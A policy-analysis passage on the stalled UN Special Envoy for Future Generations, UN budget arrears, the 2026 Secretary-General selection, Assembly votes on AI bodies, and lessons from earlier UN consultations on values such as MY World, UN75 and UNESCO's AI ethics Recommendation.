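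A week before the Summit of the Future, Global Issues' *Protect future generations from global decisions made today* (2024) described the envoy's job as arguing for better long-term thinking across the UN and sharing the findings of the UN Futures Lab, which works on foresight. In the Declaration, governments only took note of the proposal to appoint an envoy. Eco-Business overstated this when it reported that the Declaration recommended an appointment.

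Guterres treated the neutral wording as permission. On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the summit, his Under-Secretary-General for Policy, Guy Ryder, announced at a conference in Hamburg that the Secretary-General would create the post. According to Tilbury, Ryder said the appointment would come "in the coming weeks". WFM-IGP, a world federalist organisation that had launched an alliance that March to support the post and similar proposals, called the announcement a huge boost. Day admitted that he and many others had assumed the idea was dead after months of difficult negotiations. By 5 November, Stimson Center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) was already discussing whom Guterres might choose.

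He did not appoint anyone. He had appointed an envoy on technology without the Assembly's approval, so he didn't legally need it for this post either. But he did need money, and governments were about to decide how much to spend on the whole Pact.

### The money for the Pact

Guterres asked for $8.47 million to start carrying out the Pact in 2025. The request went first to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), a group of experts who examine UN spending, and then to the Assembly's budget committee, which includes every member state. ACABQ's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) divides the full sum into $5.18 million for the Pact's own chapters and $3.29 million for the Global Digital Compact, so Guterres requested no 2025 money for the Declaration on Future Generations. The day before the summit, the UN Secretariat had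 told governments that carrying out one paragraph of the Declaration would cost money, presumably in a later year.

The experts supported 7 of the 22 new posts that Guterres wanted for mediation and conflict prevention. They supported none of the ten new posts for the office that follows up the Compact, and agreed only to move six existing donor-funded posts onto the regular budget. In several cases they reasoned that the UN could do the extra work "within existing resources". The budget committee was about as strict. It approved an additional $2.9 million and seven posts, according to IISD, or roughly a third of the money requested. The committee's chair was Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who later co-chaired the Dialogue.

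Governments had "decided" on or "requested" these activities in the Pact but paid for only some of them. They had merely noted the envoy, so the post was never likely to be better funded.

In June 2025, the budget committee rejected Guterres's proposal to create a post for the envoy, and the proposed budget for 2026 no longer included one, according to UNU's *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, which Day wrote that October. Guterres had reaffirmed the envoy as a priority in Hamburg in June. Day calls the refusal a mistake but does not say which governments were behind it or what reasons they gave. Some may have objected to the cost, others to having an official who would comment on their long-term policies.

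The UN's public tracker of the Pact lists the envoy's terms of reference and budget, due by 31 July 2025, as complete and "ready for consideration when relevant". By then governments had already turned the post down. The UN cites reform and its finances as the reasons the appointment is "temporarily on hold, pending further decisions by Member States", including decisions under the UN80 reforms. Tilbury reported in the summer of 2026 that the status hadn't changed, although the working group on mandates had finished its work in March.

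### What the envoy would have been asked to do

The most detailed public account of the terms of reference is in SOIF's *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, an open letter to governments. It gives the envoy three functions:

- support member states in applying the Declaration, especially its provisions on implementation
- take part in negotiations between governments, to connect the Declaration with work on critical global issues
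- help the rest of the UN system to act on the Declaration

None of these functions is to convene the public. The first is to advise governments, the second is to advocate at meetings organised by others, and the third is internal coordination. The UN's tracker similarly describes the envoy as a "centre of leadership" that would push the agenda, at least until the whole UN system had absorbed it, so the post might not have been permanent.

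Day expected more in 2024. He saw three tasks for the envoy: representation, implementation and transformation. Representation would include publicly criticising institutions that ignored future generations. Transformation came closest to the question of what societies should aim for, because he wanted the envoy to help replace economic growth as the measure of progress with indicators that show "we are thriving on a stable planet". But he seemed to think that the meaning of thriving was fairly clear and that the difficulty was persuading governments to act on it.

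A year later he proposed that the envoy help rescue the UN80 reforms by asking what kind of organisation could best deal with the largest risks to humanity for generations to come. He also suggested that the envoy could act as an ombudsperson for small countries and young people, and demand that others consult them about major decisions. This is the only function in either article that resembles convening, and governments would still have drafted the decisions.

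The vacancy therefore matters less for deliberation than campaigners' disappointment suggests. A funded envoy would have advocated for the Declaration, but would have held a discussion of long-term values only if personally interested in doing so. A bold envoy could have organised one and presented it as support for implementing the Declaration, though governments reluctant to fund the post would probably have noticed quickly.

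### The campaign and the offer of private money

SOIF published the open letter on the Declaration's first anniversary, in September 2025. SOIF says more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals from over 70 countries signed it. The signatories include two Welsh commissioners for future generations, a Kenyan senator and the Oxford professor Thomas Hale, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for an envoy and a forum. They admit that it is not "a propitious time" for new appointments and ask for an exception. SOIF urged supporters to send the letter to their countries' missions in New York, and Generation Squeeze, a Canadian group, wrote to Canada's mission.

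SOIF also says that philanthropic funding is available for the post, although it names no donor. This complicates the official explanation that the UN cannot afford an envoy. According to ACABQ's report, the technology envoy's office received $5.27 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024. The European Union gave $1.79 million, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation $1.5 million, and Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom smaller amounts. Guterres had relied on donations to run one envoy's office for almost four years, and could have tried the same with another.

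He probably held back for political reasons. Governments had formally refused to create the post, so filling it with private money while the UN was cutting staff would have looked like defiance. The technology envoy had an easier start because governments had not voted that post down first. If this explanation is right, a donor's offer to pay for a citizens' assembly on long-term values would be most useful before anyone asked the budget committee for money.

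Another drawback of private money is that the foundations most likely to pay for a discussion of the distant future are those with strong views about it, so a government that disliked the conclusions could blame them on the donor. Several small donors from different regions would be better than one large one.

The UN's work on youth gives campaigners a more hopeful precedent, because it shows how an envoy's post can become permanent. In 2022 the Assembly decided to create a UN Youth Office, which took over from the Secretary-General's youth envoy. ACABQ counts 16 posts for the office on the regular budget, so governments can be persuaded to pay. However, WFM-Canada's *Ensuring UN Resilience through a Special Envoy for Future Generations* distinguishes representatives of future generations from those of young people. Young people already have ministries, organisations and, in many countries,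 votes, while people not yet born cannot complain to a delegate who opposes spending on them.

### What the UN has in place of an envoy

The Secretary-General's office has the task of setting up a network of focal points, staff in each UN body who would be responsible for future generations. It planned a first meeting for early 2026. The UN Futures Lab Network, which Guterres created in about 2022, trains UN staff and others in foresight. Hundreds of organisations and experts outside the UN belong to a coalition on future generations that formed at a civil-society conference in Nairobi.

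Tilbury, who was Gibraltar's commissioner for future generations, thinks people should not overlook this less visible work, because institutions change when particular staff become responsible for something and have to report on it. She is right about implementation, but none of these networks brings members of the public together. Foresight also usually means taking the goals as given and asking what might happen and how to prepare. A focal point in UNICEF could improve a school-building plan by considering the population of 2060 without asking anyone what schools should be for.

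The Group of Friends that Jamaica and the Netherlands convene is more useful to anyone who wants a deliberation, because its members are governments, and only governments can table a resolution. So far it has concentrated on carrying out the existing text.

### Arrears

The UN is short of money. NDTV (2026) reports that member states paid 76.7% of what they owed to the regular budget in 2025, leaving a record $1.57 billion unpaid at the end of the year. That was nearly 45% of the annual bill, up from about 15% a decade earlier. IISD (2025) reports that Guterres proposed cutting the regular budget by 15.1%, or $577 million, for 2026.

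Two countries owed about 88% of all unpaid contributions to the UN on 30 April 2026. The United States owed $2.04 billion to the regular budget and $2.25 billion for peacekeeping, and China owed $429 million and $870 million respectively. American officials have spoken of putting the organisation on a "starvation diet". In September, China paid its full regular-budget bill for the year, and the United States paid $725 million. The US payment reduced its regular-budget debt to $1.31 billion and removed the immediate threat to its vote in the Assembly in 2027.

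Many countries also pay late in the year, so the UN may have money in December that it needed in June. A citizens' assembly would meet on fixed dates, and if the UN ran short a month before a session, officials would look for something to postpone. The assembly would be an easy choice because no refugees or peacekeepers would depend on it.

Bringing 200 citizens together once a year for two years would cost between $1.3 million and $2 million in travel, at the rates in ACABQ's report. The report lists $248,400 for 50 people to travel to regional consultations on youth and peace, or almost $5,000 each, and $156,900 for 48 trips by members of the UN working group on data governance, or about $3,300 each. Ten-day stays would raise the total, and interpreters, staff and compensation for lost wages would add a good deal more. Each year's travel would cost less than 0.03% of the UN's 2025 regular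 budget, but a delegate would compare the cost with the $2.9 million that the Assembly added for the entire Pact. Meeting online, as the global assemblies did, would be much cheaper, but the OECD's standard is for meetings in person.

### Ten straw polls without a Secretary-General

Guterres's second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, and by early December nobody knew who would succeed him. This leaves no successor lined up to appoint the envoy or to fill the office with the most freedom to start something without a new mandate.

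To recommend a candidate for Secretary-General, the Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). Before voting, the Council holds secret straw polls in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". The National's *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll* (2026) reports that seven candidates were running in the first poll, on 30 July, and that officials destroyed the ballots after counting them. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who heads the UN's trade and development body, led with ten "encourage" votes.

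Global Times (2026) reported the tenth poll on 30 November. The permanent members used red ballots so that the other members could see how many permanent members objected, but not which ones. The figures below were leaked, like those of earlier rounds, and come from the Associated Press report in WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general*.

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Discouragements from permanent members |
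|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Four other candidates were far behind. According to Infokava, ten rounds equal the record set in 1996, and Guterres needed only six in 2016. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, said all fifteen members wanted a decision before the end of the year but the Council might have to make contingency plans. Some diplomats expected an under-secretary-general to take over as caretaker.

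The UN has managed without an ordinary appointment of a Secretary-General before. In 1950, when the Soviet Union blocked a second term for Trygve Lie, the General Assembly extended his first by three years. In 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died, it appointed U Thant as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term. A caretaker could keep the UN running in 2027 and deliver the reports that governments have requested, but would have little reason to use political influence to push for a post that the budget committee has refused, or for an advisory group on what purposes AI should ultimately serve.

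A new Secretary-General may be cautious too, because each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate. A group of Republican members of Congress has urged the Trump administration to veto Grynspan over views on abortion that they attribute to her. When a candidate can lose the job over a perceived position on one contested moral question, the others learn to avoid such questions. The winner will have spent months reassuring five governments that often disagree, and will need their support again for a second term. Ivonne Baki, one of the trailing candidates, has proposed limiting the next Secretary-General to a single five-year term, so that he or she could make hard decisions without thinking about re-election. This would help a Secretary-General who wanted to convene a discussion of values, but candidates would still face the veto when first chosen.

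Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, warned in July that great-power rivalry causes many of the UN's problems and that no single leader could save it. By December he was calling the delay "increasingly ludicrous".

### How governments have voted

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, with no vetoes, and its record is more encouraging for supporters of a discussion. Since 2024 it has taken four decisions that bear on the Pact, the AI bodies or the rules for new mandates.

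| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2024 | Not to consider Russia's amendment to the Pact | 143 | 7 | 15 |
| 26 August 2025 | Resolution 79/325, creating the Panel and the Dialogue | No vote | | |
| February 2026 | Appointing the Panel's 40 members | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| 31 March 2026 | Resolution 80/251, on how the UN creates and reviews mandates | 168 | 4 | 0 |

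The Republic of the Congo, on behalf of African states, moved to set aside Russia's amendment, which stressed national sovereignty. The first vote was therefore about whether to reopen a text that had taken months to negotiate. Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria joined Russia in voting against the motion. Many of the 143 governments that voted for it may have sympathised with the amendment but did not want to lose the Pact. All four governments that opposed resolution 80/251 eighteen months later were among the seven that had voted against the motion.

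Argentina let the Pact pass and then dissociated itself from it. Two days after the adoption, its president, Javier Milei, told the General Assembly that his government dissented, and accused the UN of wanting to decide how all the world's citizens should live. Of governments' objections to the Pact, this one applies most directly to a deliberation on long-term values. Supporters can answer that a citizens' assembly would make no decisions and would publish its disagreements, but a government that distrusts the UN would still question why the UN should raise the subject.

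Russia's amendment gave priority to deliberation between governments, whereas a citizens' assembly chosen by lot would leave governments out. Milei worried about the UN's power over individuals, while Russia worried about losing control to non-governmental groups, so an assembly designed to satisfy one would annoy the other.

Resolution 79/325 is the best evidence that governments will accept new AI bodies. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote at an ordinary plenary meeting, where any delegation, including the American one, could have demanded a vote. Six months later, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the Panel's members, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the Panel an overreach by the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United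 States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

Only 121 governments took part in that vote, so 72 did not record a position on the Panel's members. Still, a resolution on long-term values could pass easily without the support of the United States, Russia, Argentina and a dozen others. It could even reach the two-thirds majority that budgetary questions require, since abstentions don't count. Opponents could resist more effectively by arguing in the budget committee, where governments usually seek consensus, that the UN should absorb the cost, or by paying their contributions late.

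### The United States, China and the alternatives to the UN

The United States took part in the Dialogue at working level, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Its representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, stressed the adoption of AI, economic growth and "liberty-preserving" deployment. "Liberty-preserving" is a claim about what matters, and another delegate could have asked her what it covers. The Trump administration objects to governing AI through the UN more than to discussing AI.

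Other governments' priorities are a slower obstacle. In the consultations before Geneva, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, according to Tanner and colleagues, whereas most other groups put safety first. Poorer countries that lack electricity and computing power have good reasons for that order. They also hold most of the votes in the Assembly, and they would see a proposal to discuss the next thousand years as competing for money and meeting time. Sponsors would do better to present it as a chance for those countries to influence what AI is for, before richer countries decide this by building it.

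At a forum held by Brookings, a Washington think tank, on 23 July 2026, some participants said that the Assembly has so far mandated only one more Dialogue, in New York. If they are right, the Dialogue will lapse unless governments act to continue it. The Assembly fixed venues for only the first two meetings, so supporters would be unwise to assume that the Dialogue will continue without a further decision.

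Meanwhile, governments are building AI organisations elsewhere. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and critical minerals, and in June it signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has launched a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The commission's first priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline.

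The most important channel outside the UN may be between Washington and Beijing. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, their governments announced a dialogue on AI, and the American side also announced a channel for dealing with incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two countries hold most of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, so an agreement between them to delay an irreversible step would achieve far more than a General Assembly resolution. But most of humanity has no part in the talks, and two rivals whose first concern is to avoid accidents are unlikely to discuss what a good future would be.

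### Europe's strategy on intergenerational fairness

The European Union offers the best evidence that governments' interest in future generations did not end with the summit. According to Tilbury, the European Commission adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 4 March 2026 and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. This was less than eighteen months after the Declaration. The UN had by then gone about as long without appointing an envoy. Glenn Micallef, a commissioner whose portfolio includes youth and culture, is responsible for the strategy.

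The strategy has three parts. Under "Fair Policymaking", the Commission commits to using foresight, assessing how its proposals affect later generations, and involving people whom long-term decisions affect. "Fair Opportunities" covers education, jobs, housing and health, and mentions inheritance taxes as one influence on how advantage passes from parents to children. "Fair Places" covers regions in decline. The Commission also promises an Intergenerational Fairness Index that goes beyond gross domestic product.

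Most of the strategy concerns people already alive, especially the young, and a commission with its own budget and staff is much better equipped to act than the UN's Secretariat. The strategy is therefore only modest evidence that European governments would support a worldwide discussion of humanity's long-term values. The index could bring them closer to one, because officials building it must decide which inequalities between generations are unfair. For example, they must decide whether a country that leaves its grandchildren more money but fewer forests has treated them fairly. They could settle this among statisticians, or use the promise of participation to ask the public.

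When the Commission reports on its progress in early 2028, the Netherlands would be well placed to bring an EU proposal to the UN's review of the Declaration, because it belongs to both the EU and the Group of Friends.

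## What earlier UN consultations on values produced

UN officials have attempted something like a worldwide discussion of values at least five times since the mid-1990s. Two, the MY World survey and the UN75 consultation, mostly counted opinions that people already held. In the other three, some participants gave each other reasons for their views, but these participants were mainly scholars, dignitaries and government experts. UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, also adopted a declaration in 1997 that deals directly with how much the living should settle on behalf of later generations.

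### Counting opinions

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the UN Millennium Campaign launched the MY World survey in December 2012, as the Millennium Development Goals neared their 2015 deadline and before governments negotiated the Sustainable Development Goals. UN News' *‘7 million voices’ weigh in on future development agenda in UN survey* (2014) describes the survey as a response to Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's call for "the most inclusive development agenda the world has ever seen". Participants chose the six issues from a list of sixteen that would make the most difference to their own and their family's lives, and could also suggest one issue of their own.

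*The Representativeness of Global Deliberation* (Sénit, Biermann and Kalfagianni, 2017) reports 8.5 million participants from 194 countries by September 2015. More than 80% of the votes were cast on paper, through over 1,000 partner organisations. The organisers had about $1.5 million in start-up funding and reached people whom UN meetings rarely include. Of the participants, 95% lived in developing countries and 78% were under 30. But 75% came from Mexico, Nigeria, India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, largely because partners there recruited harder. More than 3,000 people volunteered in Mexico City alone.

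MY World's *Listening to 1 Million Voices* (2013) analyses the first 1.13 million votes. More than half of the participants chose each of four issues: a good education, better health care, better job opportunities, and an honest and responsive government. Action on climate change came at or near the bottom. The analysts pointed out that a changing climate would damage the food, water and incomes that people had ranked higher. This is a good argument, and participants in a deliberation would have heard it before they chose, but the survey's participants could read it only afterwards, in the report.

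The list also limited what MY World could reveal about values. It consisted of things a government might provide or protect, such as better roads or political freedoms. None of the sixteen issues was about religion, leisure or what people owe to future generations. The organisers compiled the list partly from poor people's answers in earlier research and partly from discussions then under way about possible goals, so the match between the survey and the goals governments adopted on education, health and jobs proved little. Governments also adopted a goal on climate change.

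Sénit and colleagues found nothing on the survey's website about how the results would feed into the negotiations, so participants could not hold anyone to the results. Civil society's morning hearings in New York were more closely linked to the negotiations, because the co-chairs summarised speakers' statements for governments. However, only 216 people spoke, and about a quarter of them lived in New York. In an account on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, people closely involved estimate that about 30% of the goals and targets came from proposals by non-state groups, though they were judging their own work. Esser (2017), in *The Sustainable Development Goals*, argues that states finished the agenda behind closed doors and left civil society to comment. *Empowering the Many* (2021), a book chapter on citizens and global justice, calls the consultations pioneering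 but "problematic in deliberative terms".

UN75 came closer to long-term values. Guterres launched it in January 2020 because, according to the United Nations' *UN75*, he saw the organisation's 75th anniversary as a chance to listen directly to the people it serves. The survey asked what people most wanted to see in 25 years and whether they thought people would be better or worse off in 2045. More than 1.3 million responded, according to UNDP. Anyone could fill in the survey, so it was a useful check that independent pollsters also questioned 50,000 people in 50 countries, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *UN75* reports. Devex's *UN is necessary but still abstract for most people, public surveys show* reports that 49% expected people to be better off in 2045 and 32% expected them to be worse off. These are forecasts, which don't show whether respondents wanted the future they expected.

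People could exchange reasons in UN75's dialogues. Fabrizio Hochschild, who ran the initiative, counted more than 3,500 dialogues in about 100 countries. Officials then had to turn these into findings, and the UN75 Office mapped participants' ideas and priorities onto the twelve commitments in governments' anniversary declaration of September 2020, according to IISD's *UN75 Initiative Presents Final Report, Enters New Stage*. This method would have made it hard to record a participant's doubts about any of the commitments.

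UN75 still had a more traceable influence than MY World. On the day governments adopted the declaration, a speaker whose remarks IISD published said that the consultation's final report would inform the UN's response to the declaration. The Secretary-General's recommendations followed in *Our Common Agenda*. A worldwide consultation therefore contributed to the process that led to the Pact, but only as material for a report by Guterres.

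### Scholars and eminent persons

In 1995 an independent commission on culture and development called for a global ethics, and two years later UNESCO's philosophy division started the Universal Ethics Project to look for values that all cultures could share. Yersu Kim, a philosophy professor from Seoul, directed the division from 1995 to 2000, according to the Korean Alumni Biographies Project's *Yersu Kim*. He held small meetings with philosophers and theologians in Paris and Naples. In 1999 he completed a framework that grouped values under four headings: people's relationship to nature, human fulfilment, the individual and the community, and justice.

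Santa Clara University's *A Global Ethic and The United Nations* describes the aim as an "Ethics Charter for the Twenty-first Century", but UNESCO's member states never adopted one. No government seems to have promised to consider the framework, and its main champion left the division a year later. The scholars had also been looking for common ground, so their list was easy to accept but hard to use. Most people value both nature and human fulfilment, for example, but they disagree about whether to build a dam that would flood a forest to supply a city with electricity.

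Governments did ask for the Year of Dialogue among Civilizations. Mohammad Khatami, then president of Iran, proposed it, and in November 1998 the General Assembly proclaimed it for 2001. A group of eminent persons under the Italian diplomat Giandomenico Picco, including the theologian Hans Küng and the economist Amartya Sen, wrote the book *Crossing the Divide*. In November 2001 the Assembly held a two-day debate in which many delegates mentioned the attacks of 11 September. It then adopted without a vote a "Global Agenda" sponsored by 108 states, according to the United Nations' *Assembly Proclaims Agenda for Dialogue among Civilizations* (2001).

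The UN General Assembly's *Global Agenda for Dialogue among Civilizations* (2001) gives a surprisingly demanding definition of dialogue, which includes examining one's own assumptions. The Assembly did not create a forum where anyone would have to do this. In 2005 it discussed the Global Agenda again, together with a decade for a culture of peace, according to a United Nations press release. That year Kofi Annan also launched the Alliance of Civilizations, a UN initiative proposed by Spain and Turkey that runs programmes on youth, education, media and migration.

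The Declaration on Future Generations continues this tradition with its promise to foster intercultural and interreligious dialogue. A convener who relied on that clause alone would probably get similar results, such as a supportive resolution and some youth programmes.

### Later generations' freedom to choose

UNESCO's Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations began as a campaign for rights. The oceanographer Jacques Cousteau collected millions of signatures for a bill of rights for future generations, and experts meeting in Tenerife in 1994 drafted a declaration of such rights. UNESCO's member states preferred to write about responsibilities and adopted their text in November 1997. Governments made much the same choice in the UN's 2024 Declaration on Future Generations.

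The first of the twelve articles contains the duty to safeguard the needs and interests of present and future generations. Under Article 2, people alive now should make every effort to ensure, with due regard to human rights, that future generations, like present ones, can freely choose their political, economic and social systems and preserve their cultural and religious diversity.

Article 2 therefore fixes human rights but leaves political and economic systems open. A later generation could not justify bringing back slavery by citing its freedom of choice. The drafters did not limit the choice of systems to democracies or market economies, which leaves later generations more room than Dennis Thompson's democratic trusteeship would.

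The wording of Article 2 resembles an older rule about sovereignty. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that every state has the right to choose its own political, economic, social and cultural systems without interference from other states. UNESCO's members applied a similar idea to future generations. The analogy is flawed because countries can leave each other alone, but whatever the living build, burn or teach changes the world in which their descendants will choose.

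Other articles seem to settle more. Under Article 3, present generations should ensure that humankind continues and should not undermine the nature and form of human life, and Article 6 protects the human genome. These are judgements about ends, and someone in 2300 who wanted to redesign the human body might resent them. But they can be reconciled with Article 2. If people alive now leave the genome alone, people in 2300 can still decide to change it, and they can make choices only if humankind survives until then. On this reading, people alive now should settle only what keeps later choices possible.

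Even keeping choices open for later generations involves trade-offs. French law requires the country's planned deep store for nuclear waste to remain reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can take the waste out again. Keeping the store open costs money and leaves more time for accidents. Article 2 doesn't help decide how much safety to give up for how much choice, but a UN discussion could.

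A convener could cite Article 2 of the 1997 text as language that governments have already accepted. It supports asking which decisions to leave open and counts against publishing a definitive list of humanity's goals. But the text does not bind states, and none of the ten guiding principles of the 2024 Declaration repeats Article 2. Its influence since 1997 has mostly been through other documents. A special rapporteur reviewed the text in a 2002 report to the United Nations, and governments recalled it in UNESCO's *Declaration of Ethical Principles in Relation to Climate Change* (2017). The experts who drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI in 2020 listed it among their sources.

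### From expert draft to acclamation

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence had the strongest mandate of the five exercises. In November 2019 UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all its member states, asked for a draft by its next session in 2021. The Director-General appointed 24 independent experts in March 2020, and, working online, they wrote the first version in about six weeks.

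UNESCO consulted on that version from June to August. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 online responses, over 500 participants in regional meetings, and about 500 in deliberation workshops. The consultation produced more than 50,000 comments.

Algora Lab, an ethics laboratory at the Université de Montréal, ran the workshops with Mila. *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (2021), by Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, who helped to organise them, gives a higher figure of 611 people from 54 countries. In 37 workshops, groups of eight to ten discussed one theme for two and three-quarter hours. The other 324 people attended larger, shorter sessions that were half deliberation and half webinar. The organisers admit that these sessions did not fully allow participants to form and change their preferences. Local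 facilitators presented an imagined use of AI, and participants judged whether the draft's provisions were sufficient, relevant and workable. They tested the rules against goals that the experts had already chosen. Of those consulted, 73% had a university degree.

Algora Lab's *ODAI UNESCO* (2020) improved on MY World in one respect, by inviting participants back that October to discuss the changes to the draft. But in a separate session, Indigenous people from several countries called the consultation tokenistic. Some thought UNESCO had fixed the agenda and the results in advance, and they objected to being asked so late. Noiseau and colleagues concede that the exercise had to work with a document written without Indigenous people's views.

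Representatives of 102 member states then negotiated the text online in April and June 2021, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). Their first five-day session covered so little of it that they added 12 days of informal consultations, in which 130 experts from 70 countries spent more than 40 hours on over 300 amendments. Each country could explain its reasons and, unusually for a UN negotiation, participants discussed where ideas came from. When Britain asked about the origin of a paragraph on interconnected societies, the answer was Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person because of other people.

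Delegates were still negotiating, though. Many withdrew amendments that nobody supported, which does not show that anyone had persuaded them. Several changes made the text more cautious. Governments removed the language of rights from passages on access to information because some wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also added that states would apply the Recommendation voluntarily. The experts had presented ethics as "a dynamic basis for the normative evaluation" of AI that went beyond law and human rights. Some feared that ethics might replace human rights, and members insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top.

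Japan made the best case for leaving a question open when most governments wanted to say that AI systems should not have legal personality. It replied that there was no international consensus and that the question might matter later. The provision stayed, but the rapporteur recorded Japan's objection, along with reservations from Russia, Iran, Singapore and others.

UNESCO says all 193 of its member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation in November 2021. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was not a member then and attended the negotiations as an observer. Dozens of countries have since used a UNESCO method to assess how ready they are to apply the Recommendation.

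### Who asked for the result

| Exercise | Ends as well as means | People beyond government delegations | Enough time | Freedom to leave questions open | A duty to consider the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MY World, 2012–15 | Hardly; personal priorities from a list | Yes, but self-selected or recruited | No | Yes, but nobody discussed the answers | None |
| UN75, 2020 | Partly, through hopes for 2045 | Yes | No for the survey; dialogues varied | Yes, until officials sorted the answers | None, though Guterres used them |
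| Universal Ethics Project, 1997–99 | Yes | Yes, but only scholars | Yes, for a small group | Limited; it sought shared values | None |
| Year of Dialogue, 2001 | Yes, in principle | Partly, through eminent persons | Two days in the Assembly | Limited; governments wanted a text without a vote | None for the eminent persons' book |
| AI Recommendation, 2019–21 | Partly, with human rights fixed | Partly; governments decided | Yes for governments; no for citizens | Partly; the report named dissenters | Yes for the experts' draft; none for citizens' comments |

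The number of participants does not explain which exercises had an effect. MY World had 8.5 million participants but no visible influence on the development goals. By contrast, 24 experts on AI ethics wrote the first version of a text that 193 governments adopted. The difference was that the General Conference had commissioned the experts' text and set a date to consider it. Sénit and colleagues similarly found, in three consultations on the development goals, that neither more money nor open access reliably made the process more legitimate. They recommend clear objectives, sufficient time and a formal link to the negotiations.

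Linking a consultation to government decisions limits how freely it can deal with values. The philosophers in Kim's project could discuss any value, but governments ignored them. Governments did adopt the AI experts' text, while keeping its ethics subordinate to human rights law. The model mandate would ease this restriction, because governments would reply to the participants' report without rewriting it.

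### What a new attempt could expect

The UN can probably reach millions of people cheaply if local groups do the recruiting. It can probably also get nearly all governments to accept a text on ethics within two years of commissioning it. Officials who summarise a large consultation will tend to sort the answers under promises that governments have already made. The results will probably have little effect if nobody has agreed in advance to receive them.

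The five consultations are poor evidence of how randomly selected people would discuss ultimate goals, because none of them brought such a group together to do so. The citizens in the AI workshops had less than three hours each and were given a finished draft. Much of the evidence comes from the organisers, and nobody seems to have measured whether participants changed their minds.

Political conditions have also changed since UNESCO's members agreed on AI ethics, a year before ChatGPT was released. Fewer governments then saw AI as a contest between countries, and the UN was in less financial trouble. Agreement may be harder now, but many more people have used AI and have some idea of what they want it to do, so a discussion might start from experience instead of imagined cases.

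A cheap test of whether deliberation changes people's answers may be possible quite soon. In the Pact, governments invited the High-level Political Forum to consider in September 2027 how to advance sustainable development beyond 2030, and it would be natural to run another mass survey alongside that. The survey's organisers could choose a few hundred respondents by lot, bring them together for several days of discussion and then ask them the same questions again.
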